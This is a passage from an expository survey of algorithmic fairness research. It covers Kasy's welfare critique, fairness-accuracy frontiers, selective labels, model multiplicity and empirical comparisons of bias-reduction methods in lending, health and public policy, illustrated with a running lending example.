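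A developer usually can't check these conditions, because that would require the true outcomes. One option is to simulate the bias. In a case study, *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) starts with data that it treats as correct, removes some of the minority group's favourable cases, and tests whether a constrained model can recover the right rule.

### Whose interest a fairness measure serves

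A better label would not satisfy the second group of critics. Rambachan and colleagues point out that, in the health case, cost may have been a convenient but poor measure of health, or hospitals and insurers may have wanted to predict cost itself because they were trying to maximise profit. If they did want to predict cost, the developers made no technical mistake, but the the goal of maximising profit differed from society's concern for patients' health.

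Kasy (2024) argues in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality* that most fairness research unknowingly takes the company's side of this divide. He begins with two invented cases. In the first, a company promotes the employees an algorithm predicts will add most to profit. It promotes white employees over two Black colleagues: Lakisha, who is judged likely to have children, and Jamal, who is judged likely to care for elderly relatives. An economist testifies that the algorithm is unbiased because it maximises profit.

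In the second case, a university wants to correct the underrepresentation of minority students, so it uses a different cutoff on predicted grades for each group. John, a white applicant, is rejected and complains. An auditor finds the system biased because it treats applicants with the same predicted grades differently. Under the usual notion of bias, then, only the university's system is biased, even though it reduces racial inequality and the system in the first case adds to it.

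Kasy explains the pattern with a model of hiring. Each candidate would contribute an amount $M$ to the company and would cost it a wage $w$. The company can't observe $M$, so it estimates it from the candidate's features $X$ and hires anyone for whom

$$E[M \mid X] > w$$

If the company rejects a woman and hires a man with a lower expected contribution, it loses money. Economists following Gary Becker call this taste-based discrimination. If it rejects her because women with her features contribute less on average, it makes money, and under this definition it has done nothing unfair.

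Kasy finds the same reasoning in predictive parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, which all accept unequal treatment when differences in $M$ account for it. Predictive parity is the clearest example. Economists use a version of it to test whether police discriminate when they search cars. If searches of one group's cars turn up drugs less often, the police could find more drugs by searching that group less. The test therefore treats wasted searches as the sign of bias. Kasy exempts demographic parity because it ignores $M$.

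Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, also criticize the leading definitions of fairness for considering only how the algorithm itself treats people and for comparing groups while ignoring inequality within them.

### Whether the conflicts vanish when profits are maximised

If these measures only detect lost profit, it is puzzling that they conflict with profit and with each other. Kasy's answer is that the conflicts vanish when profits are maximised. His proof uses regret, the profit a company loses compared with a company that can observe every candidate's $M$. If $M$ is either 0 or 1, and $D = 1$ means that the company hires the candidate, regret is

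$$R = (1-w)\,P(M{=}1, D{=}0) + w\,P(M{=}0, D{=}1)$$

Kasy proves that the gap between groups A and B in equal opportunity can be no larger than

$$\frac{R}{\min(w,\,1-w)}\left(\frac{1}{P(A, M{=}1)} + \frac{1}{P(B, M{=}1)}\right)$$

He derives similar limits for false positive rates and predictive parity. All of these gaps approach zero as regret does, because a company that makes almost no mistakes can't make many more mistakes about one group than about another.

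The result therefore holds only when prediction is nearly perfect, which is a much stronger condition than maximising profit with the information available. In the running example, the lender's scores contain no errors, and its single cutoff earns 45, the most it can earn with those scores. The lender still approves 68% of group A's future repayers and only 37.5% of group B's.

A lender with perfect foresight would earn 151, so this lender's regret is 106. On Kasy's scale, where the four-to-one loss ratio makes $w$ equal to 0.8, that is 0.106 per applicant. His formula then limits the gap to 281 percentage points, which rules out nothing. For the formula to guarantee a gap of 10 points or less, the lender would have to earn more than 147. (The formula gives a loose limit, so the gap could become small well before that.)

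Kasy lists four reasons why a company might miss the maximum: badly measured outcomes, records skewed by past decisions, features that an outside auditor can't see, and small samples. None of them applies to this lender. It falls short because some applicants with identical data repay and others don't, and the lender can't tell them apart.

One of Kasy's own examples has the same problem. In it, searching a car is worthwhile if the chance of finding drugs is above 50%, and police can see a warning sign on some cars. Among cars with the sign, 100% of those driven by one group contain drugs, compared with 75% of those driven by the other. The police should search every car with the sign, but doing so violates predictive parity by 25 percentage points.

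*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows that for calibrated yes-or-no predictions, raising accuracy reduces the total unfairness across several measures. An intervention that leaves accuracy unchanged can only shift unfairness from one measure to another. Accuracy can still conflict with any particular measure.

Kasy's critique is therefore stronger against predictive parity than against equal opportunity. With realistic scores, equal opportunity usually costs the lender money, so it's hard to see how it encodes the lender's interest. Kasy can fairly reply that equal opportunity still protects only people who will repay, and does nothing for the 28 people in group B who would default.

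### Judging decisions by people's welfare

Kasy would rather judge a decision rule by how it changes the lives of the people it affects. Let $Y^1$ be how well off a person would be with the job or loan, and $Y^0$ how well off they would be without it. An analyst estimates the welfare $Y$ that each rule would produce and compares the rules by the average of $v(Y)$, where $v$ gives more weight to gains for people who are badly off. In the promotion case, the analyst would look at how promotion affects an employee's income and status. If one group is worse off on average, improving its members' welfare becomes a priority.

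Gupta and colleagues propose a social planner who also looks at welfare, but averages it within each group. Kasy's version counts individuals, so it also registers inequality inside a group. In the lending example, 30 people in group B have an even chance of repaying, and they get no loan whether or not the lender equalises approval rates. Demographic parity gives the lender no reason to consider them further, but an analyst concerned with welfare would have to. By Liu and colleagues' figures, an ordinary loan would harm them on average, so the best way to help them may be something other than a loan.

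Someone still has to decide whose welfare counts, how to measure it and how much extra weight the worst off should get. The estimates also need data in which similar people received different decisions. A strict cutoff produces no such data, because everyone with the same features gets the same decision. The lottery among group B's applicants at 0.75 would produce some.

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) is more sceptical about studying algorithms on their own. He thinks their statistical properties are only loosely related to what happens to people, and that critics need to examine the organisations that use them. At the hospital, for example, doctors' decisions also affected who joined the programme.

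A company might object that it didn't cause the inequality, and that governments should correct it through taxes and public services. Kasy's framework doesn't determine who should pay. He does allow for a weighted average of people's welfare and the company's profit, but a lender using it would still have to decide how much profit to give up, now for a given gain in welfare rather than a given reduction in the gap.

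### What a better target leaves in place

Defenders of the usual framing can accept much of this and reply that a better target removes only some of the conflict. The recorded reoffending rates in Broward County are 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If the other rates in Chouldechova's equation are equal, this difference makes the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. If half of the difference came from policing, the true reoffending rate for Black defendants would be 45%, and the ratio would fall to about 1.3, reaching 1 only if policing explained the whole difference.

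A better target wouldn't help in the lending example, because the lender cares about repayment and already records it correctly. The groups' base rates still differ by 7 points. Kasy would answer that past injustice may have caused this difference, so a lender that predicts repayment accurately can still pass the injustice on. That is a good reason to care about the gap, but closing it would still reduce accuracy or profit.

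The groups also really differ in the health case, where Black patients had 1.9 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 1.2. About 12% of the sample was Black, which implies that the model trained on total cost put roughly 3.6% of Black patients and 2.9% of white patients in its top group. For the model trained on chronic conditions, the rates were roughly 6.7% and 2.5%. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, so by that standard the biased cost model is nearly fair while the better model is unfair. If the hospital corrected its target and then required equal selection rates, it would take places away from Black patients who are sicker than the white patients replacing them.

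## When fairness must cost accuracy, and when it need not

An organisation may choose the right target and keep good records, yet the most accurate model it has found may still make more mistakes about one group than the other. Whether a fairer model would be less accurate depends on how informative the inputs are about each group and how well the developers searched for models. Developers who report a trade-off may have reached the limit of what their data allow, or they may have missed a model that is both fairer and more accurate.

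### Plotting each group's error

Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Design*, work out what shapes the frontier can take. They plot each available model as a point, with group A's error on the horizontal axis and group B's on the vertical axis, so points further left are better for A and lower points are better for B. The gap here is the difference between the two errors, so a model is fairer the closer they are. The two errors are equal on the diagonal.

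The three most important points on the plot are the one with the lowest error for A, the one with the lowest error for B, and the fairest one, which has the smallest gap. If several points tie for fairest, Liang and colleagues choose the one with the lowest errors.

Dominance here depends on A's error, B's error and the gap between them. Each point on the frontier is the best choice for somebody. For example, a utilitarian minimises the total number of errors, a Rawlsian minimises the higher of the two error rates, and an egalitarian minimises the gap.

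The shape of the frontier depends on a property Liang and colleagues call group balance. Inputs are balanced if each group has the lower error at its own best point, so the two best points lie on opposite sides of the diagonal. They are skewed if the same group has the lower error at both points.

With balanced inputs, the frontier runs from one group's best point to the other's, and every step along it lowers one group's error and raises the other's. With skewed inputs, the frontier continues past the worse-off group's best point to the fairest point. Along that extra stretch, both groups' errors rise while the gap between them shrinks.

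### A balanced lender and a skewed one

Suppose a new lender wants to make as many correct decisions as possible and knows only whether each applicant has a long or a short credit history. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, 50 with long histories and 50 with short ones. In both groups, 90% of people with long histories repay. Among people with short histories, 20% repay in group A and 80% in group B, perhaps because many people in B have recently moved to the country.

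Approving only applicants with long histories is best for A, with errors of 15% in A and 45% in B. Approving everyone is best for B, with errors of 45% in A and 15% in B. The inputs are therefore balanced. If the lender approves half of the applicants with short histories by lottery, both errors are 30%. Each point taken off one group's error adds a point to the other's, so the lender is choosing how to divide accuracy between the groups. Since the lottery already makes the errors equal at 30%, fairness is no reason to accept, say, 35% for both.

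The scores in the running example are skewed. If the lender wants accuracy instead of profit and sees only the scores, approving everyone is best for both groups. The error rates are then 21% in A and 28% in B, because more of B's applicants have middling scores, and their outcomes are harder to predict. The lender can equalize the error rates only by making deliberate mistakes about applicants who score 0.9, which raises A's error rate more because A has twice as many of them. Refusing about 29% of these applicants raises both error rates to 35%.

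This rule is perverse, but it is on the frontier because no other rule that uses only the scores closes the gap with fewer errors. An egalitarian would choose it. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment on dividing payoffs in which 31% of subjects preferred a more equal split even when it left nobody better off.

The table adds the case where each lender can also use group membership. Each cell gives the error in A, then the error in B.

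| Inputs | Best point for A | Best point for B | Fairest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 15%, 45% | 45%, 15% | 30%, 30% |
| Credit history and group | 15%, 15% | 15%, 15% | 15%, 15% |
| Scores | 21%, 28% | 21%, 28% | 35%, 35% |
| Scores and group | 21%, 28% | 21%, 28% | 28%, 28% |

If a lender can use applicants' group membership, it can apply a separate rule to each group, so it never has to raise the worse-off group's error to narrow the gap. Liang and colleagues prove that the only remaining trade-off is between fairness and accuracy for the better-off group. In the running example, narrowing the gap by one point then lowers overall accuracy by 0.5 points instead of 1.5.

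This conflict depends on comparing error rates. Approving everyone also equalises approval rates, so under demographic parity the same lender faces no trade-off.

### Balance and skew in health records

Inputs tend to be balanced when they mean different things in the two groups, as a short credit history does above. They tend to be skewed when they mean the same thing in both groups but predict better in one, for instance because hospitals record richer patients' data more accurately.

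When scores are calibrated by group, as in the running example, a lender who knows a borrower's score can't predict repayment any better by also knowing the borrower's group. Liang and colleagues show that such inputs are always skewed unless a single point is best for both groups and also the fairest. With calibrated scores, then, closing the gap in errors between groups usually means making more mistakes about both.

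Liang and colleagues looked for skew in two sets of health records. The first was the hospital data from Obermeyer and colleagues' study, which covered 48,784 patients. The task was to predict who would have more than six active chronic conditions in the following year. The rule fitted to Black patients misclassified 4.2% of Black patients and 1.9% of white patients. The rule fitted to white patients misclassified 4.9% of Black patients and 1.8% of white patients. White patients had the lower error under both rules, so the inputs were skewed, and a statistical test strongly supported this conclusion.

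The second set contained 101,766 records of diabetes patients, and the task was to predict who would return to hospital. The rule misclassified about 39% of men and about 39% of women, whichever group the developers fitted it to. These inputs were approximately balanced, and there was almost no conflict between fairness and accuracy, although the predictions were poor.

In both datasets, separate rules for each group most helped people who care about both overall accuracy and the gap between groups, and did little for people who care about only one of these. This is relevant to the dispute over using race in medical algorithms, where supporters usually appeal to overall accuracy and opponents to health inequality.

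A hospital with skewed inputs can't fix the problem by adjusting its model. It needs new inputs that predict better for the worse-off group.

### Banning or blurring an input

A regulator often can't choose a company's model but can restrict the data that goes into it. Liang and colleagues study a regulator who can remove an input, coarsen it or add noise to it, after which the company chooses the most accurate rule it can find with what remains. In 1997, for example, administrators at the University of California, Berkeley coarsened law school applicants' test scores by grouping them into intervals before the admissions committee saw them.

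The regulator can reach any point on the frontier that is at least as good for the company as having no data. It can do this by reducing all the data on a person to a recommendation to approve or decline. The company will follow the recommendations as long as it does at least as well as it would by ignoring them.

This limit can leave the regulator powerless. In the running example, a lender that wanted accuracy would approve everyone whether it had no data or the full scores, so no amount of blurring would lead it to refuse anyone. In the hospital data, any simple linear rule that equalised the errors would be less accurate overall than predicting with no data. A hospital that wanted accuracy would therefore never choose such a rule, however the regulator blurred the inputs.

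Liang and colleagues assume that there are only two possible decisions and that the company minimises a weighted sum of the two groups' errors. They also assume that the regulator knows the weights and can blur the data in any way it likes.

In one example, a ban makes sense. Half of each group qualifies for something, and a test identifies those people perfectly in group A but is right only 60% of the time in group B. Without the test, the company can only guess, so the error rate is 50% in both groups. With the test, it is 0% in A and 40% in B. An egalitarian regulator would ban the test even though it reduces errors in both groups. If the regulator can use group membership when it blurs the data, it can do better by scrambling A's results until they are also right only 60% of the time, which makes the error rate 40% in both groups.

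Liang and colleagues prove two general results about bans. Both assume that each group's best point is at least as good for the company as having no data.

- Banning group membership is worse for every regulator, whatever its balance between fairness and accuracy, if and only if the other inputs are strictly balanced (each group's error is strictly lower than the other's at its own best point).
- If the regulator can use group membership, banning any other input is worse for every regulator, as long as that input would change the best decision for some people in each group.

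The credit-history lender illustrates the result about group membership. Both groups have an error of 15% when the model uses group membership, but at least one group always has an error of 30% or more when it doesn't.

These results compare a ban with the best blurring that the regulator could design, not with giving the company the input unaltered. In the test example, a company that knew everyone's group and saw the full results would still have errors of 0% and 40%, so an egalitarian regulator that could only ban or allow the test would still ban it. The best blurring also requires the regulator to degrade one group's data on purpose, which treats people differently by group even if the company's own model never uses group membership.

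The results also link the disputes over affirmative action and test scores in college admissions. A college has no reason to ignore test scores completely if it is allowed to consider race, but it might have one if it isn't. Liang and colleagues suggest that a national ban on affirmative action could therefore lead some universities to drop test scores. Their main model leaves out the limited number of places and unequal access to the tests, so it shows why a university might drop scores but does not predict that any will.

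### Inherent and avoidable costs

The frontier describes the best possible use of the inputs, and real models often fall short of it. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, Wang, He and colleagues separate the limit that a given data distribution places on every model from the task of designing algorithms that approach that limit. They call discrimination aleatoric when it comes from the data distribution and epistemic when it comes from developers' choices.

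To find the limit, they replace the search over all possible models with a small optimisation problem in eight variables. The variables are the rates of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives in each of two groups, and accuracy and the common group fairness measures depend only on these. The hard part is working out which sets of eight values the data allow, because without that restriction the best answer would always be perfect prediction.

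In the running example, equalising approval rates with full scores costs the lender 7.5 in profit. With the model that gave all of group B's low scorers the same score of 0.64, the cheapest way to equalise them is to turn away 30 of group A's best applicants, which costs 15. If the lender's data is detailed enough to distinguish B's low scorers, 7.5 of that cost is inherent in the data and a better model would avoid the other 7.5.

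Better data wouldn't necessarily remove the inherent part. Even with perfect foresight, the lender would have to turn away seven good borrowers in group A to equalise approvals, giving up 7 in profit.

### Checking a model against the best possible one

An observer can check whether a lender's model is on the frontier by searching for a better one. Auerbach and colleagues developed a test for this in 2024, and Liang and colleagues used the same approach to test for skew. The observer splits the data at random, searches one part for a better rule, and checks whether the improvement holds on the other part. Repeating this with several splits makes the result depend less on chance.

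The test requires the model's inputs and a recorded outcome for every person. It can show that a fairer and more accurate rule exists. If it finds none, the model may be on the frontier, but the search may also have been poor or the sample too small.

Wilms and Heitz's theorem on group-specific cutoffs provides a benchmark that doesn't depend on searching through models. Anyone who knows how repayment probabilities are distributed in each group, and how much the lender and applicants value each result, can try every pair of cutoffs on a fine grid and discard the dominated pairs.

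They compared this benchmark with Liu and Vicente's multi-gradient method on census records. They fitted a standard logistic regression to 5,000 records, without using group membership, and tried 10,000 pairs of cutoffs on another 40,222. The resulting frontier clearly dominated the one from the multi-gradient method.

The multi-gradient models couldn't use group membership, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. Even at the most accurate point, where both methods treat the groups alike, the multi-gradient model was less accurate. Wilms and Heitz found that it only approximated a sharp cutoff, so some of its errors were avoidable. At a gap of 5 points, it had in effect learned a different cutoff for each group without being given group membership.

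A model that falls short of this benchmark isn't necessarily a bad one, because the benchmark may be impossible to reach if the lender isn't allowed to use group membership. The theorem also covers only one fairness measure at a time, so it doesn't apply to equalized odds.

The benchmark can also be too easy to meet, because it depends on the quality of the estimated probabilities. An observer using the merged scores above would conclude that a lender earning 30 with equal approvals was on the frontier, although the full scores allow 37.5.

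The method in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) needs even less information about each person. It uses only their group and their soft label, which is the probability that they have the outcome rather than a record of whether they had it.

If someone's repayment probability is $c$, even the best decision about them is wrong with probability $\min(c, 1-c)$. The average over everyone is the lowest error that any model can achieve with the same information, which is 24.5% in the running example. To account for demographic parity, Sharma and colleagues move the two groups' cutoffs away from one half in opposite directions:

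$$\frac12 + \frac{\lambda}{2\pi_A} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac12 - \frac{\lambda}{2\pi_B}$$

Here $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the groups' shares of the population. The method sets the cutoffs on one part of the data by adjusting $\lambda$ until the gap reaches the permitted size. It then estimates the error and gap at those cutoffs on another part. A similar formula works for equal opportunity.

Sharma and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true values as the sample grows, provided the soft labels are correct and don't cluster at particular values. The running example fails the second condition, because a tiny change in the cutoff can add 40 people at once.

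The first condition is harder to meet in practice, since most soft labels come from a model. When Sharma and colleagues used noisy probabilities from a logistic regression on census data, their estimated error was still lower than that of every other method they compared. This is encouraging but doesn't show that the estimate was right. If a model gives a 0.95 probability of repayment to people who repay 90% of the time, the method will put the lowest possible error for them at 5% instead of 10%. A regulator could then blame a lender for not reaching an error rate that no model could achieve.

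### When only approved applicants have outcomes

A lender sees repayment outcomes only for the people it lends to. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and it also affects courts, which can't see what detained defendants would have done if released.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask what an observer can still learn about the frontier. They measure accuracy by each group's error and fairness by the gap in approval rates, and at first assume nothing about how the lender chose whom to approve. The missing outcomes affect both the lender's error and the error of every alternative, so the observer must use the same guess about them for both. They show how to check whether any possible set of missing outcomes would put the lender's model on the frontier.

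If none would, they can construct a single alternative rule that lowers both groups' errors without widening the gap, whatever the missing outcomes are. Suppose a lender approves ten applicants in each group of 100 from a category in which only 30% repay. Declining those ten would result in four fewer errors in each group and leave the gap unchanged, whether or not the applicants the lender had already declined would have repaid.

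If some possible set of missing outcomes would put the model on the frontier, the observer can't tell whether it is really there. In the running example, with a single cutoff at 0.8, the lender has outcomes for 90 people and none for the 110 it declined. If all 110 would have defaulted, no rule could be more accurate, and the lender can't rule that out from its records. But 70 of them would have repaid. Approving everyone would cut the error from 31% to 21% in A and from 48% to 28% in B, and would close the 30-point gap in approvals. With a strict cutoff and no further assumptions, the lender can use its records to identify bad loans, but not to identify good applicants it declined.

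To learn more, the observer has to make two assumptions. One is that approved and declined applicants with the same recorded data would repay at the same rate. This fails if loan officers acted on something they didn't record. The other is that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval, which a strict cutoff rules out. If both hold, Liu, Molinari and Velez can estimate the frontier for any measure of accuracy or fairness by giving more weight to approved applicants of kinds the lender rarely approves. They also derive a test for whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. They have not yet applied these methods to real data.

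A lender could meet the second assumption by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally decline. In the running example, lending to a tenth of them would cost 9 in expected profit, more than the 7.5 it would cost to close the whole gap in approval rates. Limiting the experiment to a tenth of the applicants at 0.75 would cost only 1.5, but the lender would learn nothing about the applicants at 0.5.

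## How much accuracy fairer models give up in practice

Some researchers have found a much fairer model whose accuracy was within 1% of their best model's. Others had to give up nearly half of a model's precision to treat two groups equally. The results differ partly because the data differ, and partly because the researchers searched for fairer models and measured the loss in performance in different ways.

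### Choosing among models already trained

A developer can look for a fairer model by training many models and measuring the accuracy and fairness of each. Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues, in *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization*, did this with the Adult dataset, the census records that Liu and Vicente also used. They imagined a benefit programme that aims to reach half of all people earning less than $50,000 a year. They trained thousands of models with different hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training, such as the depth of a decision tree. They measured accuracy by precision, the share of selected people who qualify. Their fairness score compares the shares of eligible men and eligible women whom the programme reaches, and is 100 if the shares are equal.

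One model was 44.8% fairer than the most accurate one and only 0.8% less accurate. A developer who looked only at precision would not have chosen it. Cruz and colleagues also found a wide spread of fairness among models with similar precision.

However, they picked that model from a plot, and their automatic search gave up more accuracy for fairness. The search ranks models by a weighted sum of accuracy and fairness, and puts more weight on fairness when the models found so far are more accurate than fair. They compared it with an ordinary search for accuracy on four datasets, training about 40,000 models in all.

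| Dataset | Accuracy measure | Accuracy, ordinary search | Accuracy, fairness-aware search | Fairness, ordinary search | Fairness, fairness-aware search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | Precision | 99.4 | 90.1 | 53.3 | 93.9 |
| School crowdfunding | Precision | 53.4 | 50.0 | 34.7 | 87.3 |
| COMPAS | Precision | 82.6 | 79.2 | 24.1 | 41.6 |
| Bank account fraud | Recall | 69.0 | 62.6 | 43.9 | 74.9 |

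Accuracy fell by an average of 7.3%, while fairness nearly doubled. The 7.3% depends heavily on how the search weights fairness and precision. If a point of each counts about the same, the search will keep moving to less precise models for small gains in fairness, even when a nearby model has most of the improvement with a much smaller loss of precision.

Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021) got much worse results from choosing among models in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*. They studied four programmes that can help only a fixed number of people or places, so the model ranks candidates by risk and the programme helps those at the top.

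| Programme | Event to predict | Number selected | Groups compared by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | Return to jail within a year | 500 people | Race |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | Safety violation within a year | 500 properties | Neighbourhood income |
| Support for students, El Salvador | Dropping out by the next school year | 10,000 students | Age relative to school grade |
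| School crowdfunding, United States | Project not funded within four months | 1,000 projects | School poverty |

The first three were real projects with government agencies. Lamba and colleagues measured accuracy by precision among those selected, and fairness by comparing the groups' recall, the share of people with the predicted outcome whom the programme selects. Equal recall across groups is also called equal opportunity. In the models chosen only for precision, one group's recall was 30% to 100% higher than the other's.

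They tried choosing the most precise model within a limit on disparity, and choosing the fairest model within a limit on lost precision. Both methods worked badly. In the crowdfunding case, they could remove the disparity only by giving up nearly half of the precision. In the mental health case, they gave up a lot of precision and still had an average recall ratio of 1.27, meaning that the programme would reach one group's at-risk members at a rate 27% higher than the other's. In San Jose, no limit of either kind reduced the disparity.

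The crowdfunding results of Lamba and colleagues can be compared with those of Cruz and colleagues, who also used DonorsChoose data, selected 1,000 projects and compared schools by poverty. Cruz and colleagues lost only 3.4 points of precision, partly because they stopped short of equality, at a fairness score of 87.3. They also searched a wider range of models, including neural networks, while Lamba and colleagues chose from a fixed grid of about 60 combinations for this problem. Lamba and colleagues warn that the apparent trade-off depends on which models are in the grid. A developer whose fairer models all lose a lot of accuracy may therefore have tried too few models.

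### Using different cutoffs for each group

Lamba and colleagues had much more success when they kept the most precise model and changed how many people it selected from each group. This removed the disparities entirely in most cases, with negligible loss of precision in all four programmes.

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, give more detail on the same four problems. They found the cutoffs that equalised recall in one period and tested them on the next, as an agency would have to. In Johnson County, the unadjusted models they chose had 40% to 100% higher recall for white people than for Black people. Adjusting the cutoffs brought the ratio between the two groups' recall close to 1. In an initial test there, the adjustment lowered precision by an average of only 0.06 percentage points.

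No programme's precision changed by more than one percentage point, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The lack of significance is weak evidence that the adjustment doesn't reduce precision, particularly in El Salvador, where there were few periods to test. The one-point limit is more useful, because it means that for 10,000 students, the adjustment would give at most about 100 more places to students who would have stayed in school anyway.

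Scarcity probably explains much of this result. Suppose the lender in the running example has money for only 60 loans. Ninety applicants each have a 90% chance of repaying, 60 in group A and 30 in group B. A lottery among them would give loans to about 40 people in A and 20 in B, leaving a gap of 20 points. Lending to 30 people in each group instead would close the gap without changing the expected number of repaid loans.

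With money for 90 loans, the lender would have no spare applicants at 0.9. To approve 45 in each group, it would have to replace 15 people in A at 0.9 with 15 in B at 0.75, and precision would fall from 90% to 87.5%. The findings from the four programmes therefore apply best to organisations that can help only a small share of the people in need, and less well to a lender that already approves everyone it expects to profit from.

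Other methods were less reliable. When Lamba and colleagues removed group membership from the inputs, the models became somewhat fairer in two programmes, no fairer in San Jose and slightly less fair in Johnson County. Changing the mix of groups in the training data helped in only some programmes. Zafar and colleagues' training constraint reduced disparities slightly in three programmes and worsened them in the fourth. Lamba and colleagues attribute this to the constraint equalising error rates at the model's original cutoff, when a programme with 500 places uses a much higher one.

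### Why a fairer model can be nearly free

Model multiplicity is the main theoretical reason to expect that fairness can improve with little loss of accuracy. It means that many models have nearly equal accuracy but treat individuals or groups differently. Researchers call the set of models within a given distance of the best accuracy the Rashomon set.

In the running example, a lender that wants only accuracy should approve everyone at 0.9 and 0.75. It can approve or refuse any of the 50 applicants at 0.5 without changing its expected accuracy of 75.5%. There are 2⁵⁰ ways to make those decisions, about a quadrillion, and depending on which it chooses, the gap in approval rates ranges from 30 points in A's favour to 20 points in B's.

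If the lender chose one of these rules at random, it would most likely get a gap of about 5 points in A's favour. Only about 4% of the rules close the gap exactly, so the lender can equalise approval rates without losing accuracy, but it has to search for one of these rules.

*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) also finds, in theory and on three datasets, that a model picked at random from the Rashomon set is usually much less fair than the fairest one in it. The paper advises companies to set the tolerance to the largest loss of accuracy they can accept, because the number of available models grows very quickly with it. But a company should expect to lose all the accuracy it allows, because with enough data and a small tolerance, the average model in the set is that much less accurate than the best one.

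Dai and colleagues' Rashomon set is larger than any developer's because it includes every possible way to assign decisions to the people in a dataset. They acknowledge that ordinary training might never produce some of these models. Multiplicity also means that whether an applicant at 0.5 gets a loan depends on which of many equally accurate models the lender happened to choose.

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) concludes that multiplicity means a trade-off between accuracy and fairness is not always inevitable. This matters for US firms because the law may require them to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

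### What retraining achieves

Training involves random choices, such as which records to use, so repeating the same procedure gives a different model each time. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) measured how much multiplicity ordinary training produces. They trained about 4 million models on samples from three datasets, covering income, employment and mortgage applications. They used three standard methods, with and without a fairness toolkit, and compared approval rates for white people and everyone else.

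Disparity often differed by about 20% between the least and most unequal models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. Choosing the least unequal model would therefore reduce accuracy only slightly in most cases. The main exception was random forest models on the mortgage data, where accuracy might fall by about 5%.

The 20% spread is the gap between the best model and the worst, so a lender that would otherwise have chosen a typical model would gain less. Hays and colleagues trained their models on samples of 3,000 people, whereas real lenders may have records on hundreds of thousands or millions. They expect models trained on more data to vary less, which would leave less to gain from retraining.

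The search can be short. After about 60 models, each additional one reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percent on average. Training all 4 million models would have cost about $165 at commercial rates, though training on larger datasets costs more.

Hays and colleagues also give developers a rule for when to stop. The expected gain from another model is the chance that it beats the best one so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the chance of beating the best of $t$ models never exceeds

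$$1-\left(\frac{t-1}{\alpha}+1\right)^{-1/(t-1)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the upper bound on the chance that another model improves on the best so far is about 11% after 61 models and 1% after 1,001. If the best model has a gap of 10 points, another can reduce it by at most 10, so the expected gain is at most 1.1 points after 61 models and 0.1 after 1,001. The developer stops when this maximum expected gain falls below the smallest gain worth the cost of training another model. The rule is cautious, and in the experiments it generally led to training tens of models more than necessary.

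### A comparison of mortgage models

A lender can also compare different types of model instead of retraining one type repeatedly. Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, recommend this as a cheap first step, particularly for organisations with few resources. They trained five common types on US mortgage applications from 2021 and compared them on six fairness measures. The table shows three of these measures, each as the percentage-point gap between white and Black applicants.

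| Model | Equal opportunity | False positive rate | Predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6 | 10 | 18 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 5 | 4 | 19 |
| Decision tree | 11 | 17 | 14 |
| Naïve Bayes | 14 | 5 | 18 |
| Random forest | 24 | 43 | 3 |

The random forest was generally the most accurate, with a median accuracy just above 67%. It had the smallest difference in predictive parity and the largest on every other measure. A lender that judged fairness by predictive parity would see no trade-off, since the most accurate model would also be the fairest. If it judged by equal opportunity, it would see a large one. (The figures for equalized odds simply repeat those for equal opportunity, although the formula given in the study would produce different numbers for most of the models.)

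Samad and colleagues then simulated a lender with $1 billion that funds the applicants it considers most likely to repay. They compared the expected value of the loans with the share of Black applicants denied. The random forest without race as an input had the highest loan value but denied a larger share of Black applicants. Naïve Bayes with race denied the smallest share of them. Models that used race generally had higher loan values and often denied fewer Black applicants. In their college admissions study, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues found a similar benefit from including race as an input.

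The simulation can't show how much a lender would lose, because the public mortgage data don't record defaults. Samad and colleagues assumed that every approved applicant would repay and every denied applicant would default. Accuracy in this study therefore measures how often a model agrees with past lenders. If those lenders refused Black applicants who would have repaid, a model that approved them would look less accurate.

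### What the large benchmarks found

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, by Cruz and Moritz Hardt, is the strongest comparison of methods. They trained 11,000 models on six datasets of 49,000 to 2.3 million records each. They measured fairness by equalized odds and found that no method beat applying group-specific cutoffs to the most accurate model.

Earlier studies had often found that more elaborate methods did better than group cutoffs, and Cruz and Hardt trace this to two errors. First, the studies compared models at different levels of fairness. Researchers usually set group cutoffs to make error rates exactly equal, while the competing methods made them only roughly equal, which gives up less accuracy. Second, the studies started from different underlying models, so a method could seem better at fairness just because its scores were more accurate.

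To correct the second error, they reset each fairness-trained model's group cutoffs for the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. This step, which they call "unprocessing", shows how good the model's underlying scores are, so that they can compare all the models on equal terms. On three of the five census tasks, a model trained with a fairness method had the best scores. Fairness training can therefore help, possibly because some of these methods use much more computing time, but setting group cutoffs was still the best way to use the resulting scores.

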